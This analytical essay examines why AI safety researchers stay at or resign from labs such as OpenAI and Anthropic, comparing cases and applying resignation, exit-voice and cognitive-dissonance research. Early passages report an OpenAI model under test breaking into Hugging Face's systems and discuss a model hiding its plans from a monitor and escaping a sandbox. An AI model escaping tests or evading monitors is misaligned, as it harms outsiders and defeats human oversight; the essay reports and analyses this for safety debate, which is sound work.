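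The company's record might not show the change. If each release had a 2% chance of disaster, someone who worked on twelve releases would have about a 78% chance of never seeing a disaster. She might reasonably feel that the method worked.

Robinson argues that iterative deployment becomes too dangerous as models grow more capable. He doesn't deny that it used to work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". He could think the policy was right for the models of 2023 but not for those of 2026, which may help explain why he worked under it for years before rejecting it.

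Constantin reports that Robinson pointed to OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Iterative deployment assumes that the developer decides when a model first affects the outside world and can start with a few users. When a model breaks out of a test, the developer no longer makes that decision, and the people harmed never agreed to try the model.

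The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, when mistakes are supposed to do little harm. OpenAI could answer that it learned from this failure too, since the attack didn't end in catastrophe and the company could use it to improve its test systems. It could also cite the model for long tasks that it had paused and then restored, because a limited trial of that model found problems the tests had missed. But if testing itself can harm outsiders, OpenAI needs strong safeguards before it knows what a model can do, and it can't rely on the next failure to learn which ones.

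### Nuclear plants and a "broken" culture

Robinson thinks AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow, careful planning keep a single human mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote in a passage Constantin quotes.

Engineers call layered safeguards defence in depth. If three barriers each fail once in a hundred times, independently of one another, all three fail together only once in a million. In practice the failures are often connected. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out nearly all of the plant's backup generators. Safeguards for AI could have the same weakness. A lab might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, use a second model to monitor it and keep it in a sealed test environment. A model clever enough to hide its plans from the monitor might also be clever enough to escape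 the test environment, so the lab can't calculate the overall risk by multiplying the separate failure rates.

The nuclear industry also learned a good deal by trial and error. American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and international experts began writing about "safety culture" after Chernobyl in 1986. Robinson can fairly reply that AI companies could borrow the lessons without having the accidents. Some lessons should transfer well, such as investigating near misses and giving people the authority to stop work. Others may not, because engineers can calculate a reactor's behavior in far more detail than anyone can predict a new model's.

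Robinson told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). The News International also describes his complaint as about the culture, not a missing rule. He had led the drafting of the company's main rules on dangerous abilities, so he was in a good position to judge. A rule can require adequate safeguards before the release of a model above some level of risk, but somebody still has to decide whether the safeguards are adequate. If tests are inconclusive three days before a launch, that decision will depend on whether people feel able to ask for another month.

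Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working and said they try to make good choices, but he wrote that "as the company sprints from one launch to the next", it doesn't achieve the care he thinks necessary. If he is right that OpenAI already had conscientious people and that the pace kept them from taking enough care, the inside-influence argument has a problem, because adding or keeping one more such person would help only if that person could change the pace.

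Matias (2026), who knows Robinson, took the resignation to mean that he had decided the problem was "too endemic to solve from the inside". He called Robinson one of the most principled and pragmatic people he knows. A friend's praise isn't evidence about OpenAI, but Robinson's pragmatism matters because outsiders learn little about an employer from someone who resigns at the first disagreement. Robinson had accepted a great deal of compromise, or at least stayed through many launches, before he left.

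His call for regulation fits this reading. A regulator has no launch date to meet, so it can insist on the extra month when employees can't. Regulation may do less to change the culture, because a company can treat a safety case as paperwork just as easily as its own policy.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. According to Constantin's summary, the company also said it was making sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage.

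The first part is a sensible response to the Hugging Face attack. It also follows iterative deployment, since OpenAI was repairing a weakness it had found, so it doesn't answer Robinson's objection to relying on that method. The last part comes closer, because if OpenAI holds back a model's abilities until it can control them, it no longer has to learn from failures that it can't. But it would have to measure both the abilities and its control over them before the model becomes dangerous. Robinson had helped write the policy meant to do this, and he left unconvinced that the company was careful enough.

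OpenAI's decision to shelve the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model was better evidence in its favor than its statement. It made the decision in the week the essay appeared, after the model failed the company's own safety tests. The News International also described OpenAI as pausing training. A company that cared only about the next launch would have released Astra or made the tests easier. The decision doesn't refute Robinson, because he was complaining about the care OpenAI takes throughout its work, not just when it decides whether to release something. But safety staff stay to bring about decisions like this one, and he left at about the time OpenAI made it.

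Days before the essay appeared, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the three safety researchers who disputed its reasons on NPR. Sputnik's summary also mentions a continuing reshuffle among the company's safety staff. The dates are too close together to show whether these events came before Robinson's resignation. He had probably been working on a long magazine essay for some time, so he may well have decided to leave before he heard about the dismissals. The dismissals could have reinforced an opinion of the culture that he already held.

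### Zoë Hitzig and advertising in ChatGPT

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over a danger that could arise without a model going rogue. She is an economist who spent two years at the company, where she worked on early safety policies and helped shape how it built and priced its models. In her *New York Times* essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.*, she wrote that she had once believed she could help the people building AI get ahead of the problems it would create.

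That hope depended on OpenAI still being undecided about some important things, including how it would make money. In the week she left, the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Hitzig wrote that this confirmed her "slow realization" that OpenAI had stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer. Like Kokotajlo, she had been doubtful for some time, but she could also point to a particular decision that ended her hope.

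Hitzig feared that advertising based on what people tell ChatGPT could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect or prevent. She didn't think advertising was wrong in itself, and she accepted that AI is expensive to run. But people confide in ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and religious doubts, partly because they believe it has no motive of its own in answering. Someone's searches may reveal that he is looking for a divorce lawyer, while his conversations with a chatbot may also reveal that he is frightened of living alone, and its replies can be tailored to that fear.

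OpenAI had promised to label advertisements clearly, keep them separate from ChatGPT's answers and not let them influence those answers. Hitzig expected the first version of the advertisements to follow these rules, but thought later versions might not, because the company was building a business that would give it strong reasons to break them.

She compared this to what happened at Facebook, which had promised in its early years that users would control their data and could vote on changes to its policies. In 2012 Facebook held a vote on whether to abolish the voting system. Most voters wanted to keep it, but the result would bind the company only if 30% of all users voted. Fewer than 1% did, and Facebook abolished the system.

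Altman had once seemed to share some of Hitzig's unease. In 2024 he said "I hate ads" and called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". He may have sincerely changed his mind as the cost of serving hundreds of millions of non-paying users became clearer. OpenAI's best argument for advertising is that it lets those people keep using a good version of ChatGPT. But an employee who had been reassured by Altman's dislike of advertising would have learned that it didn't guarantee OpenAI would avoid ads.

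Hitzig's objection also reveals a problem with iterative deployment that Robinson's does not. Repeating the cycle of release, measurement and adjustment improves whatever the company is trying to improve. If OpenAI measures how often a model helps someone make a poison, later versions should do it less. The same process should increase advertising revenue if OpenAI measures that, and some of the changes that increase it may make people easier to influence. Robinson worried that OpenAI would meet a failure too large to repair, but the failure that concerned Hitzig could happen gradually, through changes that don't individually look like broken promises and that nobody would think to repair.

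Hitzig argued that OpenAI did not have to choose between advertising and an AI that only the well-off can afford, and suggested other ways to pay for free access. Businesses that use AI to do work they once paid people to do could pay a surcharge to subsidise everyone else. If OpenAI did carry advertisements, an independent body with binding powers could control how it used personal data, or a trust or cooperative could hold the data with a legal duty to the users. The surcharge might be hard for one company to impose, because its business customers could move to a cheaper rival. The other two proposals are more practical, but OpenAI would have to give up control over valuable user data.

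Hitzig could have stayed to argue for them. She knew about pricing, and the advertisements were only a test, so it may not have been too late. Her chances were probably getting worse, though. It is easier for a researcher to object to an advertising business while it is still a plan than after colleagues' jobs depend on it and the company has begun to count on the revenue.

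## What kept them there and what changed: the cases compared

The table compares Hitzig with ten other people. She explained both what she had hoped to do at OpenAI and what ended that hope, while most of the others have explained one much better than the other. "At the time" means the person gave the reason while working at the company and before deciding to leave. An empty cell means the accounts of the case give no clear answer.

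| Person | Reason for staying | When they gave it | What changed | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | | | Lost faith in OpenAI after the debate over its Preparedness Framework and the board crisis | Worked at METR |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Hoped OpenAI would become more careful as AGI came closer | Afterwards | Lost the hope gradually; the board crisis "sort of sealed" it | Heads the AI Futures Project |
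| Jan Leike | Thought OpenAI was serious about alignment, and labs were among the best places to work on it | At the time, 2023 | His team couldn't get the computing power it needed | Joined Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage | Thought OpenAI's new structure protected its mission, and colleagues shared his concern | At the time, 2019 | Couldn't publish freely enough; expected to do more good outside | Independent policy work |
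| Rosie Campbell | OpenAI supported her unusual policy research | Afterwards | Brundage left and OpenAI dissolved the team | Planned a break |
| Steven Adler | | | Feared the race between labs | Signed the brief against OpenAI's restructuring |
| Mrinank Sharma | | | | Planned a poetry degree |
| Zoë Hitzig | Thought she could help OpenAI get ahead of the problems AI would create | Afterwards | OpenAI began testing advertisements | |
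| Alex Turner | Wanted to change Google from inside | Afterwards, though his campaign dates from the time | Google signed the Pentagon contract | Turned down OpenAI; had no job when he published his essay |
| Jacob Coxon | | | Pressure to race, and models that were harder to monitor | Left the industry; campaigns for government limits |
| David Robinson | | | Thought failures were growing and the culture was "broken" | Called for nuclear-style regulation |

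Only Leike and Brundage gave a reason for staying before they had decided to leave, and Brundage gave his reason five years before he left. Five of the eleven gave no clear reason for staying.

Sharma's letter is too vague to confirm the account in *The world is in peril* (Müller, 2026), which describes him as unable to reconcile his work with his values. People also often leave AI companies without mentioning safety. Tech Brew (2026) noted that two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left with friendly farewells in the same week as Sharma and Hitzig. By then, half of xAI's founders had left.

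Adler came closer to giving a reason for staying in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He recalled that after Anthropic's founders left, OpenAI's leaders worked hard to reaffirm its non-profit status and mission, and that this was central to keeping the company together. He was talking about the staff in general, so his own cell in the table stays empty. His account supports Todor Markov's claim that OpenAI used its charter to retain people, but not Markov's further claim that the charter was a smoke screen.

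### What could defeat each reason

A researcher may stay because of the company's conduct, their own influence, rival companies, or ties such as colleagues and money. Different things can undermine each of these reasons.

Employees can check a belief about their company's conduct by watching what the company does. Leike believed his team could get more computing power, but OpenAI's managers proved him wrong by turning down its requests. The advertisements largely disproved Hitzig's hope. Kokotajlo's belief was about what OpenAI would do later, so he could only become less confident in it.

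A reason of this kind could also stop applying without the company behaving any worse. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that Robinson wrote that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable.

People test whether they have influence by trying to use it. Turner tried for months and failed. Saunders helped get the Preparedness Framework changed but still resigned, because he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders and his influence didn't make up for that.

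Brundage and Campbell had believed in working from inside, but came to think they could do more outside. Brundage expected to lose access to some information about the newest systems, though he thought there was plenty of public information to justify a sense of urgency. Leike's research needed the newest models, which may be why he still believed in working inside a lab when he moved to Anthropic. The belief in working from inside held up better than any other reason in the table. Even Brundage, as he left, was recommending OpenAI to most people who could get a job there.

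Beliefs about rivals are the hardest to check from inside a company, because they concern what other companies would do if it slowed down. Coxon rejected the race argument partly because he thought American labs had become more likely to agree to slow down. The evidence that week was mixed. Nolan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had just written that racing towards AI that improves itself was risky. He favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. But OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best released model. A researcher at Anthropic could take Pachocki's post as a sign that OpenAI would accept a deal, or the new model as a sign that it wouldn't.

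Personal ties can end, but evidence can't refute them because they aren't beliefs. Campbell lost a close colleague and then her team. Nobody in the table says that money kept them in the job, but this proves little because few people would say so. Coxon left before he owned any Anthropic shares and told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills presumed that earlier leavers had waited until their shares vested. If so, some people who would have resigned anyway may have timed their resignations to the vesting schedule.

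OpenAI's exit agreement probably kept few people in their jobs, because those who have described it mostly learned its terms when they left. It was more effective at keeping former employees quiet.

### Slow doubts and sudden events

Some of these people lost trust over months or years, while others point to a particular event. In *An Alternative Approach* (1994), the organisational researchers Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell proposed a model of resignation from ordinary jobs that helps to distinguish the two. They argued that many resignations start with a "shock", an event that jars someone into thinking deliberately about the job. The event needn't be bad or even surprising, and could be a pregnancy, a merger or an unexpected job offer. Earlier researchers had mostly treated resignation as a gradual process in which people become dissatisfied, look for another job and leave when they find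 one.

From there the model allows several routes:

- The event matches a plan the person already has, such as "I'll quit if I get into medical school", and they leave without much further thought.
- They have no plan, so they ask whether the job still fits their values and goals. If it doesn't, they leave without having another job to go to.
- They ask the same question but compare the job with a particular alternative before deciding.
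- No shock occurs, and they slowly realise that the job no longer suits them.

Hitzig had probably decided, or nearly decided, to leave OpenAI before it began testing advertisements, in which case the tests ended her review of the job rather than starting it. The timing does suggest that she left after a shock. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she left on a Monday, in the week the tests began, and her essay appeared two days later. The tests also clashed with her goal of helping OpenAI get ahead of such problems. But she described a "slow realization", and she had worked on pricing, so the tests can hardly have surprised her. A newspaper essay also usually takes more than two days to write and edit.

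Kokotajlo is only partly the opposite case. He lost confidence gradually, but he also went through the board crisis, which was as big a shock as most employees ever experience, and he stayed for five months after it. The model covers slow dissatisfaction and sudden events, but it doesn't easily describe someone who experiences both and then waits.

Most of the people who cite an event when explaining why they left had doubts before it. Months before Google signed the Pentagon contract, Turner recorded a forecast of whether he would leave DeepMind. Campbell had been unsettled for about a year when OpenAI dissolved her team. Leike had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for a long time before his breaking point. In these cases, the event seems to explain when someone left better than why they wanted to leave.

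Nobody in the table is known to have followed the route that begins with a plan. Turner's forecast comes closest, but he was predicting whether he would leave, not deciding what would make him leave. Saunders recommended such a plan only after he had resigned. His advice makes sense under Lee and Mitchell's model, because someone with a plan doesn't have to weigh their values, friends and shares again when something goes wrong.

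The model concerns whether a job suits the person doing it, so it leaves out an important question that safety staff also ask, which is what will happen at the lab if they leave. An alignment researcher such as Evan Hubinger can treat the discovery that his employer is reckless as a reason to stay, while the same discovery would give an accountant a reason to leave.

It also doesn't explain why so many people experience the same shock and stay. The board crisis affected everyone at OpenAI, and the Hugging Face attack alarmed researchers at several companies. In *Why People Stay* (2001), Mitchell, Lee and colleagues argued that people remain in a job partly because of their links to others, how well they fit in, and what they would have to sacrifice by leaving. Campbell's reliance on Brundage is one such link, and unvested shares are an obvious sacrifice, but neither depends on whether the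 company is acting responsibly.

### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman was more interested in how a departure affects the organisation. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he wrote that when a company, school or state gets worse, the people who belong to it or rely on it can leave (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice). Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice more time to work.

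Exit and voice also affect each other. Managers listen more to people who might leave. But once those people leave, they can no longer complain from inside, and the ones who care most about quality often leave first. One of Hirschman's examples was a declining state school. The parents who care most move their children to private schools, and the state school loses the people who would have fought to improve it.

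Turner objected for months before he resigned. Hirschman's theory suggests that he failed partly because Google could have replaced all of the roughly 250 people who signed his petition. In November 2023, by contrast, nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave, and the company couldn't have survived without them. When Turner resigned, Google also lost one of the contract's most persistent critics, much as the school in Hirschman's example loses its most demanding parents.

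Coxon, by contrast, is not known to have objected publicly before he resigned, apart from signing *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and he has objected a great deal since. On 9 November he spoke to about 200 people at Stanford with the political scientist Rob Reich. According to Grayson's *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (2026), he said that the labs want to go as fast as possible and pay "lip service" to slowing down so that their employees don't leave in a "mass exodus".

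If he is right, employees already have power over the labs because they might leave, but so far they have mostly changed what the companies say. His claim is about executives' motives and would be hard to prove. It also doesn't account for Nolan's report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done. Those pauses presumably delayed their work and cost them money. Both companies were also said to be working on more powerful models, so Coxon could reply that the pauses didn't change their direction.

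He told Grayson after the event that people needed to "start publicly freaking out more". He thinks organising nationally works better than protest aimed at companies. He still felt he was "shouting into the wind" two months after one of the industry's most widely read resignations.

Hirschman was writing about organisations in decline, which doesn't describe Coxon's complaint very well. Coxon objects to what Anthropic is trying to do and doesn't say that it had become worse, so its managers couldn't have won him back by fixing a recent fault. Resigning also made him much easier to hear, so in his case exit was a form of voice. Hirschman allowed for this when he discussed people who resign in protest and keep fighting from outside.

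He also considered organisations whose harms people can't escape by leaving. Someone who quits a government that is starting a war, or a lab that might cause a catastrophe, will still suffer the consequences along with everyone else, which gives them a reason to stay and try to prevent the worst. Hirschman had in mind the Washington officials who doubted the Vietnam War but didn't resign. He accepted that the more dangerous a government's course, the more useful it may be to have some doubters still in office when the crisis comes.

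But he thought officials relied on this argument too readily. He drew on James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House. Thomson described how President Johnson's administration turned its doubters into official critics, whose objections everybody expected. The others could feel they had heard the opposing case. Hirschman added that a doubter who accepts this role gives up his strongest weapon, the threat to resign.

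Hubinger's position is uncomfortably similar to that of Johnson's doubters. Anthropic employs him to work on the danger, he says publicly that nobody has solved it, and the company carries on. Unlike most of them, he has told the public as well as his colleagues, which makes him harder to ignore. Still, if something would make him resign, telling Anthropic's leaders what it is would probably give him more influence.

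### One company or the whole race

Most of the people who left in 2024 had lost trust in OpenAI or could no longer do the work they wanted there. Two years later, Coxon rejected the AI race itself.

The cases don't divide neatly by date, though. In his 2024 essay, Brundage already argued that a race between democracies and autocracies would encourage developers to cut corners, and he called racing a rival country as fast as possible an especially bad idea. Adler's January 2025 statement was almost entirely about the race. Hitzig and Turner, who left in 2026, objected to a decision one company had made. Robinson falls between them and Coxon. He complained about OpenAI's culture, but The News International also quotes him as saying that AI firms in general aren't being "nearly careful enough".

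Anthropic's growth may explain part of the change. In 2024, someone who thought OpenAI was careless could move to a smaller company that seemed more careful. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was one of the leaders, so moving there no longer solved the problem for anyone who thought the leading companies were all going too fast.

Leike and Markov objected to one company and joined another. Coxon objected to the race itself, which is much harder to square with joining another lab, and left the industry. But a person's complaint doesn't determine where they go. Kokotajlo had lost trust in OpenAI and Brundage left it on good terms, yet neither went to another lab. Kokotajlo makes forecasts and Brundage studies policy, so both could continue their work without a lab's unreleased models. Their jobs may explain what they did next about as well as their opinions of OpenAI do.

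Since his resignation thread, Coxon has become more specific about what should replace the race. At Stanford he proposed that no more than 5% of the computing power used for AI go to training new models. An international agency, perhaps resembling the physics laboratory CERN, would monitor chips to enforce the limit. In 2024 Brundage had cited "CERN for AI" as an example of a proposal that was too vague. Coxon's version does include a limit and a way to check it, although inspectors would need a reliable way to tell training from the other work the same chips do.

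Reich also asked him what career advice he would give students. Coxon said that technically minded ones had about a year to contribute at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over the work of improving itself, and "after that, it's all politics for all of us". He may have meant this more as a forecast than as a recommendation, but students who took it as advice would be joining the race he had left two months earlier.

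## Did they justify staying to themselves, or respond to evidence?

In his farewell email, Kokotajlo worried that he and his colleagues at OpenAI were "rationalising our actions". Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested whether people talk themselves into believing that their actions are right. The most famous experiments seem to show that they do, but other researchers have had trouble replicating the results.

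### Changing your mind to match what you said

Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, gave 71 male students at Stanford an hour of deliberately dull work. The students spent half an hour repeatedly filling a tray with spools and emptying it, then half an hour turning pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told most of them that his usual assistant couldn't come, and offered them either $1 or $20 (more than $200 today) to tell the next volunteer that the tasks had been fun. The volunteer was really working for the researchers. A control group didn't have to tell anyone anything.

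Afterwards an interviewer who appeared to have nothing to do with the experiment asked the students to rate how enjoyable the tasks had been, from −5 to +5. The control group's average was −0.45 and the $20 group's was −0.05. The students paid $1 to lie gave the highest ratings, averaging +1.35.

Festinger and Carlsmith explained this by cognitive dissonance. They thought the discomfort depended on D/(D + C), where D is everything that clashes with what the person has done and C is everything that supports it. To use invented numbers, suppose that saying something you don't believe adds 4 to D. If $1 adds 1 to C, the fraction is 4/5, or 0.8. If $20 adds 12, the fraction falls to 4/16, or 0.25. Unlike a student paid $20, a student paid $1 had hardly any reason to have lied, but he could feel better by deciding that the pegs had been quite interesting.

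On this theory, a researcher at an AI company who admits that she stays for the high pay has little need to convince herself that the company is good for the world. The pressure to believe that is greatest on someone who can't give money as her reason, perhaps because she has told everyone she would leave if the work seemed harmful. Many safety staff are probably in that position.

Festinger and Carlsmith left 11 students out of their results. Five had suspected the trick. The other six wouldn't go along with it: three refused the money, two told the woman that the experiment was really boring, and one demanded her phone number so he could explain later. These exclusions removed seven of the 27 students in the $1 group and four of the 24 in the $20 group. Leaving out people who refuse can exaggerate an effect like this, because they are probably the least willing to change their minds. The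 students who refused are also the ones who most resemble someone who resigns from an AI company.

Sixty-five years later, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested a newer version of the experiment, which varies freedom of choice instead of money, on 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Most of the students were assigned to write arguments for something they disliked, usually a large rise in tuition fees that a university committee was supposedly considering. The experimenter reminded some of them that they could refuse and told the others to begin. A third group wrote about other policies. If the theory is right, students who felt free to refuse should have warmed to the fee rise more than those who had to write, because they couldn't blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

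On a scale from 1 to 9, approval averaged 2.60 among the students who had heard that they could refuse and 2.66 among those who hadn't. The reminder made students feel freer, but it made no difference to their opinions. Students who wrote about other policies averaged 2.14, so writing the arguments raised approval by about half a point.

Some psychologists thought the experiment hadn't tested the theory fairly. Students in the group with no choice still rated their freedom to refuse at 4.44 out of 9, so they may have felt responsible too. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), Pauer and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that students moved towards the view they had argued for only if they reported feeling free. In *When Replication Fails* (2024), Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues replied that in nine earlier studies the group with little choice had felt even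 freer, and the researchers had still reported the predicted effect. They added that people with strong opinions may feel less free and be harder to persuade, which would produce Pauer's result without dissonance. They don't claim to have disproved the theory, but they list about a hundred earlier experiments of this kind, nearly all with fewer than 35 people in each group, and results from groups that small are often wrong.

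Vaidis and colleagues suggest that the students may simply have persuaded themselves by thinking up arguments. This effect may matter more for safety staff than the one the study didn't find. People who work at a controversial company often have to defend it to job candidates, journalists and worried relatives. Leike spent hours explaining to podcast listeners why OpenAI was a good place to work on alignment. If the result carries over, arguing for a lab makes people believe their own case slightly more. The students wrote for at most five minutes, though, and nobody knows whether the effect grows over years of such explanations. Persuading yourself with a good argument isn't necessarily self-deception, but the danger is that an employee spends much more time on the arguments for her company than on those against it.

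### Adding to a bad investment

In 1976 the organisational researcher Barry Staw published an experiment on escalation of commitment. Business students imagined running a company's finances and chose which of its two divisions should get $10 million for research and development. They read what had happened over the next five years, and half of them learned that their chosen division was doing badly. They all then divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

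*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that in Staw's experiment, students who had chosen a division to fund gave it 64.8% of the new money if it was doing badly and 46.0% if it was doing well. The difference was smaller among students who hadn't made the first choice themselves. Staw concluded that people put more into a failing project partly to prove that they were right to start it.

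Armstrong and colleagues then tried the same thing with decisions about advertising and product design. Across seven comparisons, students put an average of about 54% back into their original choice after bad news and about 55% after good news. In a 2021 study in Economics and Business Review, Michał Białek, Michał Węgrzyn and Ethan Meyers used a Polish translation of Staw's materials. Their 365 participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better, and it made no difference who had made the first choice.

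*A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) does report partial support for Staw. FORRT's page *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, which tracks attempts to repeat his experiment, lists the Polish one as a failure and another from 2022 as mixed. In 2012, Sleesman and colleagues reviewed more than 160 studies and found stronger support for a related idea, that people are more likely to continue with a failing project when they have already spent a lot of time or money on it. A researcher who has spent five years at a lab could easily be reluctant to leave for this reason, whether or not she needs to prove that joining was right.

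Armstrong and colleagues also objected that Staw's students didn't have enough information to know which division was the better investment, which is a problem even where the effect does appear. Research can take years to pay off, and a division that is losing money may need more of it. So a student who put $13 million into the losing division may have been defending his pride or making a sensible bet.

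A safety researcher who responds to a careless launch by working harder may be unable to admit that joining was a mistake. Or she may have concluded, correctly, that the company needs more safety work than she had thought. We can't tell which just from the fact that she stayed.

### Remembering what you used to think

Someone who has left may misremember what she was thinking. George Goethals and Richard Reckman tested this kind of memory in a 1973 experiment described in *Our Secret Attitude Changes*. They asked high school students for their views on social issues, including busing children between schools to promote racial integration. A couple of weeks later, the students discussed busing in small groups whose members had all given similar answers. Each group also included someone who worked for the researchers and had prepared good arguments for the other side.

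Many students changed their minds. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check. Students who hadn't taken part in a discussion remembered accurately, but those who had been persuaded remembered their old opinions as much closer to their new ones than they had been. Students who had favoured busing even recalled, on average, having opposed it.

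If this happens to people who leave AI companies, a researcher who has lost faith in her employer may sincerely remember having had less faith than she did, and so think her doubts began earlier than they did. But the students' old opinions about school busing were easier to forget than the reasons for taking a job, and the students had only an hour or so to get used to their new opinions.

For *Becoming an Ex* (1988), the sociologist Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a former nun, interviewed 185 people about leaving a role that had mattered to them. They included former nuns, doctors and prisoners, as well as divorced people. Leaving usually began with doubts, which made people reinterpret things they had taken for granted. They then looked for alternatives and eventually reached a turning point. This was often a small event, but it let them announce their decision and eased whatever conflict they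 still felt.

Several of the AI researchers, including Leike and Hitzig, describe leaving in much this way. Someone who leaves after doubting her employer for two years has to explain why she is leaving now, and an event gives her an explanation. Ebaugh's interviews can't show how often doubts lead to leaving, because she spoke only to people who had left. People who stayed may have had the same doubts and forgotten them once they faded.

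Self-justification could also lead people to remember their doubts as starting later than they did. Someone who left and admits to three years of doubts has to explain why she ignored them for so long, so she has a motive to remember them as recent. Kokotajlo resisted that motive when he said he should have left before the board crisis. But he could also be misremembering his doubts as earlier than they were, so his admission doesn't prove that his memory is accurate.

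### Three signs of self-justification

Dissonance theory can explain almost anything a safety researcher does. If she worries less after joining a lab, she may be making her job easier to live with. If she worries more, she may be convincing herself that the lab can't do without her. Sleegers and colleagues warn that a theory with so many escape routes may be impossible to refute. Three signs would be better evidence of self-justification than the mere fact that someone stayed:

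- Her reasons for staying change, but her decision doesn't.
- She never sets conditions for leaving, or moves them once the company has met them.
- What she later remembers differs from what she said at the time.

Each of these can also happen for innocent reasons. Someone may rent a flat because it is cheap and stay because she likes the neighbours, without deceiving herself.

Brundage is the researcher who most appears to have changed his reasons to justify staying. In 2019 he cited OpenAI's structure and his colleagues as reasons to be there, but by 2024 he was recommending working there because staff could influence the company. The change is suspicious because the newer reason is much harder to disprove. But Brundage had gone from research scientist to adviser to the board, so he had far more influence in 2024 than in 2019. He was also leaving OpenAI by then, and was explaining why other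 people should work there.

Hassabis is a clearer example of someone justifying staying to himself, if Turner is right that he came to prefer a seat at the table only after Google refused him a semi-independent board. But this is Turner's account of Hassabis's thinking, and Turner had recently failed to persuade him.

Turner and Hitzig, by contrast, left once their reasons for staying no longer held. Leike is harder to classify because he gave up on OpenAI but kept working at another frontier lab. He didn't need a new reason to do so, though, since he had already recommended Anthropic by name in 2023.

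No one in these cases is known to have set conditions for leaving while still in the job. This is weak evidence of self-deception, because hardly anyone in any profession writes down what would make them quit. Suppose that 95% of people who are deceiving themselves have no written conditions, and that 90% of people who are thinking clearly have none either. Learning that a researcher has none would then barely change the odds that she is deceiving herself. Some researchers may also have had private conditions, since telling your employer what would make you leave can be awkward.

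If a researcher had set a condition for leaving and then changed it in order to stay, that would be much better evidence that they were justifying staying to themselves. Kokotajlo comes closest, since he stayed for months after his plea to Altman had changed little. But there is no sign that he had decided beforehand to leave if Altman ignored him.

People who still work at the labs could easily supply the missing evidence. For example, one of them could write that she will resign if her company releases a model over the written objection of its safety team, and give the note to a friend outside the industry. If circumstances changed so much that resigning would be foolish, she would at least have to explain to her friend why the condition no longer applied.

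Checking someone's memory requires a statement they made before deciding to leave, and few such statements exist. Leike's praise of OpenAI in 2023 is hard to reconcile with his later remark that he had disagreed with its leaders "for quite some time". Both statements are open to doubt, the later one because of the busing experiment and the earlier one because he was recruiting at the time. But he may have described both periods fairly, since his team's worst difficulties seem to have come between the two statements.

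Todor Markov's claim that OpenAI's charter had been a smoke screen all along could reflect a changed memory. There seems to be no record of what he thought of the charter while he worked there. Kokotajlo and Saunders became more certain about the Bing test in India between June and August 2024, although they cited no new evidence. Their claim concerned Microsoft's conduct and not their own motives, but the change shows that people can become more certain of an account within weeks.

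Campbell does best on this test, because her farewell message and her later testimony agree closely. But she wrote the message after deciding to leave, so it doesn't show what she thought earlier. Brundage's accusation that OpenAI rewrote its history with GPT-2 is the easiest of its kind to check, because he could point to what the company did at the time.

For Leike, Turner and Hitzig, the simplest explanation is that they had a reason for staying, saw it fail and left. Kokotajlo's last five months at OpenAI look more like inertia than like a response to evidence. For most of the others, there is too little material from before they decided to leave to say much either way.

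### How much should one bad event count?

How long someone stayed is also weak evidence. Suppose Nina and Tom join a company together, each 70% confident that it is responsible. Over the next few years it does several alarming things, such as rushing a launch or breaking a promise about computing power, each of which is twice as likely if the company is irresponsible.

Nina gives each event its full weight, treating it as twice as likely at an irresponsible company as at a responsible one. She starts with odds of 7 to 3 that the company is responsible. After three events the odds are 7 to 24, so her trust has fallen from 70% to about 23%. Tom finds an excuse for each event and treats it as only 1.3 times as likely at an irresponsible company.

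| Bad events so far | Nina's trust | Tom's trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 1 | 54% | 64% |
| 2 | 37% | 58% |
| 3 | 23% | 52% |
| 8 | 1% | 22% |

If both would resign once their trust fell below 25%, Nina would leave after three bad events and Tom after eight. With a bad event every four months, Nina would leave after a year and Tom after two years and eight months. If Nina had stayed that long, she would have had almost no trust left. Yet both could truthfully write in their resignation letters that their doubts had grown gradually until they reached a breaking point. Each event lowered their trust, but because they could only stay or leave, the last one looks like the cause.

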